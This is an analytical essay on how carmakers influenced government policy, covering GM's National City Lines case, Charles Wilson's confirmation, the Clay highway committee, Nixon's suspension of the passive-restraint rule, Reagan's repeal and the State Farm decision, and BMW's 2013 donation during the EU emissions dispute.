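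Historians disagree about how much the industry's work mattered. John Rae attributed the growth of driving largely to Americans' love of cars. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public had decided to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Norton argues that cities had to change their idea of a street before driving could become convenient, and that businesses that sold cars organized the change. He has strong evidence about who wrote and promoted the rules, but it is less clear that the rules would have been very different without those businesses. Car ownership was rising quickly, and Lefferts himself said that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

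### National City Lines and the streetcars

Streetcars shared the roadway with cars, so heavier traffic slowed them down. Norton thinks this helped bankrupt the street railways. Cities and companies replaced many of them with buses. A more famous explanation for their decline is that GM bought the streetcars to destroy them.

National City Lines was a holding company that bought local transit systems across the country. GM, Mack Trucks, Firestone, Phillips Petroleum and Standard Oil of California invested in it or its affiliates starting in the late 1930s. In return, the transit companies agreed to buy the investors' products. By 1947, when federal prosecutors brought charges, National City Lines and its affiliates owned or controlled 46 transit systems in 16 states.

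In March 1949 a federal jury in Chicago convicted GM and its partners of conspiring to monopolize the sale of buses, fuel and tires to these transit companies, but acquitted them of conspiring to monopolize the transit business itself. The judge fined GM $5,000 and each convicted executive $1. GM's fine was the maximum the Sherman Antitrust Act then allowed for an offense, so it isn't evidence of favoritism, but the judge could have fined the executives more.

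The popular version of the story owes much to Bradford Snell, a Senate staff lawyer who argued in 1974 that GM had set out to replace electric transit with buses and eventually cars. The jury found that the investors had shut other suppliers out of a market, which did not require it to decide whether GM had that goal.

The history of individual cities gives some support to each side. Pacific City Lines, an affiliate of National City Lines, bought Sacramento's streetcars in 1943 and 1944 and ended the service in less than three years. But a National City Lines subsidiary was still running streetcars between El Paso and the Mexican border in 1960. St. Louis began replacing streetcars with buses in the 1920s, more than a decade before National City Lines existed. Minneapolis and Washington also gave up their streetcars, though National City Lines owned neither system.

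The street railways had serious problems before GM invested in them. Many had city contracts that fixed the fare at five cents, while wages and materials became much more expensive during the First World War. They often had to pay for paving the streets around their tracks, which drivers then used for free. The main St. Louis company went into receivership and did not emerge until 1924. A 1935 law also pushed electric utilities to sell their transit companies, often to buyers with little interest in old tracks.

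GM probably sped up the switch from streetcars to buses in some cities and profited from it, but there is little good evidence that streetcars would have survived in most places without National City Lines. The episode is also weak evidence about political ties, because GM got its contracts by investing in its customers, and the federal government prosecuted it.

The Justice Department continued its civil antitrust case against GM and its partners after GM's president, Charles Wilson, became secretary of defense. Its lawyers were still pursuing the case when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued *United States v. National City Lines* in December 1953, and they were still appearing against GM in the court's 1955 decision of the same name, more than two years after Wilson took office.

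### Charles Wilson's shares and what he said

Dwight Eisenhower chose Charles Wilson as secretary of defense while Wilson was still running GM, a major supplier of military vehicles. Wilson owned more than $2.5 million in GM shares and did not want to sell them, according to his official Department of Defense biography. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned him in a closed hearing on January 15, 1953, and held another hearing about the shares on January 23. Under pressure from the committee, he agreed to sell them.

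At the first hearing, Senator Robert Hendrickson asked whether Wilson could make a decision that badly hurt GM if the country's interests required it. Wilson said he could, but that he could not conceive of such a case because he had long believed that "what was good for our country was good for General Motors" and vice versa (transcript quoted in Library of Congress, 2016).

The committee did not release the transcript for several days. Reporters heard that Wilson had simply said that what was good for General Motors was good for the country (Conversable Economist, *What's Good for General Motors*, 2012). Democrats used the shorter version to portray Republicans as too friendly to business.

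Wilson's defenders rightly complain that he is misquoted, and American Heritage points to his record at the Pentagon, where he cut $5 billion from the budget and about 40,000 jobs in his first year. His actual words are still a reason for concern, because an official who cannot imagine a conflict between his company and the country is unlikely to notice one when it arises. A rule that relies on such an official to step aside, as the White House proposed for Elon Musk in 2025, would offer little protection.

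The senators could demand more from Wilson because he needed their votes to be confirmed. Musk's White House post did not require confirmation, so no committee could make him choose between his shares and the job.

Wilson's office gave him influence over military contracts but no direct authority over roads. Selling his shares removed his most obvious financial reason to favor GM, but not his loyalty to a company he had led for more than a decade. The case for GM's influence on highways depends more on the people the White House asked for advice.

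### The Clay committee

GM was promoting new roads before Eisenhower took office. On November 20, 1952, about two weeks after his election, it announced a prize for the best essay on how to plan and pay for the highways the country needed. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's highways, won.

On July 12, 1954, Vice President Richard Nixon presented Eisenhower's plan for a $101 billion highway program to the nation's governors, according to Richard Weingroff's *General Lucius D. Clay*, a Federal Highway Administration history. Ten days later, the White House decided to ask Roger Kyes, a GM executive who had been Wilson's deputy at the Pentagon, to chair an advisory committee on the plan. Kyes declined by telegram, according to White House files published by the Eno Center for Transportation. A month later, the White House turned to Lucius Clay, a retired general.

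Clay was a close friend of Eisenhower and had helped choose the first cabinet, including Wilson. He also sat on GM's board. The four members he recruited to the committee were the builder Stephen Bechtel, the banker Sloan Colt, the head of a company that made construction machinery, and Dave Beck, president of the Teamsters union. All four led organizations that could gain from a large highway program, and no member came from a railroad or a transit company.

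Not all of the committee's ideas originated with its members. Federal road officials had already studied a national network in reports of 1939 and 1944, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Clay's group also relied on those officials for data, and requested so much that it delayed another report the officials owed Congress.

Eisenhower had also decided in advance that he wanted "self-liquidating" road projects, which would pay for themselves, mainly through tolls, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1953-1954*. Clay's instructions were to find a plan that would pay for itself without adding to the national debt, Weingroff reports in *Kill The Bill*.

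Clay proposed a federal corporation that would sell $20 billion of 30-year bonds and repay them from fuel taxes. Interest would cost about $11.5 billion:

$11.5 billion ÷ $20 billion ≈ 58 cents for each dollar borrowed

Because the corporation would do the borrowing, the debt would not count as part of the national debt. Critics in Congress thought this was an accounting trick.

### Congress rejects the bond plan

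Democrats had won control of Congress in November 1954. On March 11, 1955, Clay defended his plan before a Senate subcommittee led by Albert Gore, a Tennessee Democrat (Clay 1955, *Statement of General Lucius D. Clay*). The Senate instead passed Gore's bill, which did not include the bonds in Clay's plan.

On July 27 the House voted down the administration's plan, 221 to 193. It then rejected a Democratic alternative, which would have raised taxes on fuel, tires and trucks, by 292 to 123. Trucking, oil and tire companies all wanted more highways, but each wanted others to pay for them. Their lobbying helped defeat the Democratic bill and delay the highways by a year.

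In 1956 these groups accepted a compromise, the Federal-Aid Highway Act, which Eisenhower signed in June. The act raised taxes on fuel and tires and put the money into a trust fund, so that the federal government would pay for the roads as they were built. It would cover 90 percent of the construction costs.

Congress rejected Clay's financing plan but kept much of the highway network he proposed. His committee had recommended that the federal government pay $25 billion of the network's estimated $27 billion cost, or about 93 percent, which was close to the federal share in the final act.

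GM would sell cars to people who used the new highways whether bonds or taxes paid for the roads. The choice mattered more to trucking and tire companies, which would pay much of the tax. The defeat of the bonds is therefore only limited evidence that GM lacked influence.

Historians also dispute how much credit belongs to Eisenhower. *Partisanship and Permanence* argues that his plan had largely failed and that the interstate system came out of a partisan fight in Congress. Other historians emphasize that he made highways a national priority in 1954. Clay's friendship with Eisenhower mattered less if Congress deserves most of the credit, since the votes came from members who owed neither man anything. It mattered more if Eisenhower does, although the White House had announced a highway program before it chose Clay. Either way, the new roads helped Ford and Chrysler as well as GM.

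## Automakers, heads of government and vehicle rules: airbags and European emissions limits

On April 27, 1971, the chairman and the president of Ford asked President Richard Nixon for relief from a vehicle safety rule. Three days later, a White House aide told the transportation secretary to suspend the rule. Nixon secretly recorded the April 27 meeting, so it is far better documented than any conversation between Musk and Trump. There is much less evidence about a European case from 2013. Germany held up a limit on car emissions the same week the public learned that BMW's main shareholders had given the governing party 690,000 euros.

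### The passive-restraint rule

The first version of federal safety standard 208, from 1967, required only seat belts. Too few people wore them, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. Regulators mainly had airbags in mind. From 1971 they also considered automatic seat belts, which close around the occupant when the door shuts.

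Transportation Secretary John Volpe doubted that airbags would work until he saw test films in 1969, according to a history from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers. Joan Claybrook, who worked at the agency, recalled that he then wanted an administrator with a positive attitude toward airbags. He chose Douglas Toms. His choice shows that a political appointee can use a vacancy to make an agency stricter as well as more lenient.

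Carmakers had real technical objections. At a public meeting in August 1969, General Motors described a test in which an airbag threw back a child-sized dummy with lethal force. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz said they could not meet a 1972 deadline. Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag to reporters outside the hall, but it did not inflate when he pushed the button.

By early 1971, the department had adopted a rule that gave the companies more time. Cars built after August 15, 1973, would have to protect unbelted people in a head-on crash at 30 miles an hour. Two years later, the requirement would extend to every kind of crash at that speed. General Motors and Chrysler had objections but accepted the requirement, while Ford and American Motors strongly opposed it.

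### Ford and Iacocca in the Oval Office

Nixon had asked to meet the leaders of all four big carmakers. In a memo on April 21, his aide Peter Flanigan suggested separate meetings, warning that the public might think the president had "sold out" if favorable decisions followed. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca came to their meeting without their competitors. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), a collection of White House records, includes the memo.

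The National Archives' transcript, reproduced in Frontline's *Rollover*, shows that Nixon sided with Ford and Iacocca before they had made their case. He called his views "extremely pro-business" and said that safety problems were greatly exaggerated. Ford then estimated that federal requirements would add between $100 and $800 to the price of a car by 1975. Iacocca argued that Japanese carmakers, who paid much lower wages, would take the market.

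They also asked for the rule to be suspended before the following Monday, Ford Motor Company's deadline for challenging it in court. Iacocca said that his lawyers thought the department could do this. Henry Ford II told Nixon that the president could improve many things at the department just by calling. Nixon promised to look into airbags, but added, "I will not judge it until I hear the other side."

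On April 30, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman telephoned Volpe and said that the president wanted the order suspended that day, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*. Volpe objected that Nixon had not heard both sides, and that Ed Cole, the president of General Motors, had told him the company could meet a 1973 deadline if it had a choice of methods. Ehrlichman replied that Nixon did not want to listen to both sides like a judge. He said that the carmakers had persuaded Nixon that the rule was a bad idea, and that the industry "are basically our friends". Volpe said it was a mistake but agreed to comply.

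### How the White House hid the order

Volpe and the president's aides then arranged for the change to look routine. In a letter to Nixon on May 12, Volpe proposed to repeal or drastically modify the rule around June 14, when his department would answer the industry's petitions. He wanted to do this in the "least politically damaging manner". Five days later, Ehrlichman told another aide, Charles Colson, to let the carmakers know that Nixon himself had ordered the review and decided its outcome.

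Flanigan negotiated a new version with the carmakers. In September, he told Nixon that Volpe, fearing a political backlash, wanted an earlier deadline than they had agreed. The leaders of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors accepted the earlier date but would say in public that they had wanted a later one.

Readers of the *Federal Register* and the newspapers would have seen only a department answering petitions and an industry complaining about the answer. A complete set of public documents about a rule can therefore omit the most important decision. Archivists transcribed the recording under a court order in April 1983, for a lawsuit against General Motors.

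The private documents show that access to the president caused the suspension. Ehrlichman wrote that Ford and James Roche of General Motors had convinced Nixon in separate meetings. But Nixon was already inclined to agree with them. On April 22, before Nixon met Ford, an aide drafted talking points for him to use with Volpe. Under them, the department could not issue such a rule without the industry's agreement and a White House review. The meeting probably influenced when and how Nixon acted more than it changed his views.

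The evidence about money is weaker. The Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2024) lists the topics of a 12-minute conversation between Nixon and Ehrlichman on the afternoon of the Ford meeting. They discussed campaign contributions and Henry Ford II, and later airbags and delay. The log does not show whether they connected the contributions to airbags. Ehrlichman later testified that his memo to Colson conveyed Nixon's wish that he "hit up the Ford people for a political contribution".

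Mother Jones (1977) reported that Ford gave nearly $50,000 to Nixon's reelection campaign soon afterward. The article places Chrysler's president at the meeting, but the tape records Iacocca, so the magazine's donation figure needs a better source. The transcript contains no offer of money, though many passages are inaudible. The records show that Nixon granted a favor and then wanted a donation, not that Ford bought the decision in advance.

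### From the ignition interlock to the Carter rule

The revised rule of February 1972 postponed mandatory passive restraints by two years. Until then, a carmaker could instead install an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. According to Mother Jones, the idea came from Ford, which reasoned that drivers who had to wear belts would not need airbags.

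Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. In October 1974 Congress banned any standard that required it and gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive restraints. Mother Jones cited congressional staff who said that Ford had written the ban, and called the episode a "double fix". This account is hard to believe without better evidence. The D.C. Circuit, recounting the rule's history in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), attributed the ban to public irritation.

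The table shows how often the requirement changed.

| Date | Who acted | When cars would need passive restraints |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1971 | Volpe's department | From August 1973 |
| February 1972 | The department, after Nixon's order | From August 1975 |
| 1975 | NHTSA | From August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Secretary William Coleman, under President Ford | No date |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams, under President Carter | Large cars from model year 1982, all cars by 1984 |
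| October 1981 | NHTSA, under President Reagan | Never |
| 1984 | The Transportation Department, under Reagan | In stages from September 1986 |

Some delays had causes other than pressure from carmakers. Coleman found passive restraints affordable and technically ready, but feared the public would resist them as it had resisted the interlock. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Adams, who took office the next month, thought the trial was unnecessary and reinstated the requirement within months. The appeals court upheld the Adams rule in 1979, and Congress did not use its veto.

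### Reagan's repeal

American carmakers lost more than $4 billion in 1980. On April 6, 1981, President Reagan announced measures to help them, including regulatory cuts that he said would save the industry and consumers more than $9 billion over five years (Reagan Library, 1981). The recommendations included reviewing the passive-restraint rule, ending a high-altitude emissions rule and weakening bumper standards (The Christian Science Monitor, *US seeks letup to aid Detroit*).

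The White House thus presented the possible repeal as economic aid before NHTSA had heard any comments on it. When the agency repealed the rule that October, it instead concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion. The Adams rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly belts that an owner could easily detach for good.

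Carmakers had weakened the case for the rule by choosing the least effective way to comply with it. But they had already spent a substantial part of the $550 million needed to comply, so they had not simply waited for a repeal.

Luger (2009), in *The Triumph of Corporate Power*, treats the Reagan years as a victory for the automakers, but acknowledges that few people in 1981 doubted the industry was in crisis. Reagan announced his reasons and gave relief to the whole industry, so the repeal is better evidence that he disliked regulation than that he was doing a friend a favor.

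### The State Farm decision

The insurer State Farm, which pays claims after crashes, sued. In June 1983, the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had repealed the rule unlawfully. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its decision follows from the facts. A court will normally strike down a decision if the agency did any of the following:

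- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence;
- gave one too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still accepted were effective. Its repeal notice did not discuss that option, and all nine justices agreed that this was a failure. Justice White also wrote for the Supreme Court that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", and that the industry's choice of a poor alternative was no reason to drop the standard.

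The justices split 5 to 4 over the belts. In NHTSA's surveys, belt use was 84 percent in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts and 34 percent in those with ordinary ones. In 1980 Chevettes, the figures were 70 and 31 percent. The agency discounted these results because buyers had chosen the cars and the Rabbits had interlocks. The majority thought that NHTSA had not explained why forgetful drivers would not benefit. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, found the explanation adequate. He added that a change of administration after an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess its rules, provided it stays within the law.

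Under *State Farm*, a president can reverse a safety rule, but the agency has to justify the change. This applies to NHTSA's current work on standards for cars without manual controls. The decision is less useful against the kind of influence Ford had in 1971. A court reviews the reasons an agency publishes, so a well-argued repeal can survive even if a company leader privately asked for it. White also wrote that repealing a rule requires more explanation than not making one, so the ruling gives outsiders little help when an agency never starts a rule.

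In 1984 the department issued a new version of standard 208. It required passive restraints in all new cars after a phase-in that began on September 1, 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. Carmakers could meet the requirement with automatic belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags, starting with 1998 cars and 1999 vans and light trucks. The first of these deadlines came more than 25 years after Nixon's meeting with Ford.

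### Lives lost to the delays

Any estimate of the deaths that delay caused depends on how many people the devices would have saved. In 1971 the department predicted that passive restraints would save 600 lives in the first year and 5,500 in the tenth, when nearly every car would have them. If all cars are replaced over about ten years, the cars built in one year will save roughly as many people over their lifetimes as a fully equipped fleet saves in one year. Each year of delay then costs about 5,500 lives, and the two years that followed Nixon's order cost:

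2 × 5,500 = 11,000 lives

This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the first airbags would have worked as well as regulators hoped and that the rule would have taken effect on time. A federal appeals court rejected part of the rule's test procedure in 1972, which might have delayed it anyway. The estimate also ignores the people the interlock saved by making them wear seat belts.

The cost of the 1981 repeal depends mostly on belt use. NHTSA estimated that the Adams rule would save 8,750 lives a year if use rose from 11 to 60 percent, a gain of 49 percentage points. But the agency said that it could not count on a gain of even five points. If the benefit is proportional to belt use, a five-point gain would save:

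8,750 × 5 ÷ 49 ≈ 890 lives a year

The Adams rule would have covered all new cars from September 1983, three years before the replacement began to take effect. The loss from those three years of production would be:

- with a five-point gain: 3 × 890 ≈ 2,700 lives
- with a 49-point gain: 3 × 8,750 ≈ 26,000 lives

In the Chevette survey, belt use more than doubled even though the 1980 cars had no interlock, which suggests a figure well above the lower one. But the buyers of those cars may have been unusually careful. Both figures leave out the gradual introduction of the new rule after 1986, so they understate the full delay.

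### Mashaw and Harfst on NHTSA's retreat from rulemaking

The airbag dispute is central to an influential theory about why NHTSA makes so few demanding rules. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 article by Mashaw and Harfst, divides the agency's history into periods. Until 1974 the agency mostly wrote standards, some of which forced carmakers to develop technology they did not want. Companies won important court challenges to those standards, while judges readily supported the agency's recalls. Congress reacted similarly, and Reagan's program of regulatory relief reinforced the trend. By the mid-1980s, the agency had largely turned from rules to recalls.

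Mashaw and Harfst call the years from about 1986 to 2002 an "ice age" for rulemaking. Congress then ordered NHTSA to write more rules, but the agency mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, such as electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Companies had little reason to sue over such rules. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that many cars would have had the equipment anyway, and argue that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to more deaths. They also find that recalls had no demonstrable effect on overall road safety.

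Mashaw and Harfst's theory offers an explanation for lenient regulation other than political influence. An agency that expects to lose in court and anger Congress will avoid strict rules even if no executive ever calls the president. They thought self-driving cars had strengthened this habit, because NHTSA preferred to publish nonbinding policy and keep recalls in reserve. Similarly, no federal standard covers driving software today, and regulators rely mostly on defect investigations.

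Critics dispute the wider claim that legal procedures have "ossified" rulemaking, or made it too slow and cumbersome to work. Jason and Susan Yackee tested the claim against the number and speed of federal rules between 1950 and 1990. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support Mashaw and Harfst's earlier account of fewer rules and more recalls at NHTSA. Richard Pierce, also a law professor, defended the claim in a reply to the Yackees.

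Mashaw and Harfst answer that broad counts compare dissimilar agencies and lack a baseline for how much rulemaking to expect. They also say the more interesting question is how an agency adapts, since NHTSA kept working but changed its methods. This is a fair reply to studies of the whole government, but it is less convincing against Coglianese, who was disputing their claims about NHTSA itself. A count of rules alone cannot settle the dispute, because a rule that forces a new technology counts the same as one that copies industry practice.

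### Germany and the 95-gram limit

In October 2013, the European Union was close to limiting carbon dioxide from new cars to 95 grams per kilometer from 2020. The limit applied to averages, not to each car, and companies that sold heavier cars had higher targets. It still worried German makers of large cars. BMW's average was well above 95 grams, according to Fox News. On October 14, environment ministers gave in to Germany's demands to scrap the agreement. The German government had said the agreement would cost jobs and damage the country's premium carmakers (EurActiv, 2013).

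The next day, the public learned that three members of the Quandt family, which owned almost 47 percent of BMW, had each given 230,000 euros to Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). They had made the transfers on October 9, according to DW's *BMW's CDU donation under fire* (2013). Jürgen Trittin, a former leader of the Greens, wrote on Twitter that the Quandts had bought Merkel's climate policy.

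The CDU said the money was "completely unrelated to any individual political decision". According to The Irish Times' *BMW family donation to Merkel's party stokes lobbying row*, a family spokesman said the family had decided in January to give it but waited until after the September election to avoid becoming involved in the campaign. The gift was legal, and the party disclosed it, as German law required for donations above 50,000 euros.

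Ministers had already postponed a decision in June, four months before the money arrived, which counts against the accusation that the money caused the delay. Christina Deckwirth, a campaigner who criticized the donation, told The Irish Times that there was no clear link between it and the ministers' meeting, and saw it as part of the industry's continual lobbying.

The family's explanation does not fully rule out a connection, because if they decided in January, party leaders could have known about the gift before the June postponement. Nobody has produced evidence that the leaders knew, or a record of anyone asking Merkel to act in return. Even without a donation, she had reason to protect carmakers, which were among the country's largest employers, and a chancellor from another party would have faced the same pressure.

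The final compromise gave Germany part of what it wanted. Under EU Regulation 333/2014, each company could leave the dirtiest 5 percent of its new cars out of its average in 2020, but had to count them all from 2021. For example, suppose that 95 of every 100 cars averaged 95 grams and the other five averaged 200. The true average would be:

(95 × 95 + 5 × 200) ÷ 100 ≈ 100 grams

A company with a 95-gram target would still have complied in 2020. Until 2022, companies could also count each very low-emission car as more than one, up to a limit. These concessions applied to every carmaker in the EU, but they most helped companies with many large cars, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen's Audi and Porsche brands. BMW, the Quandts' company, benefited from Germany's resistance and would have done so even if the family had donated nothing.
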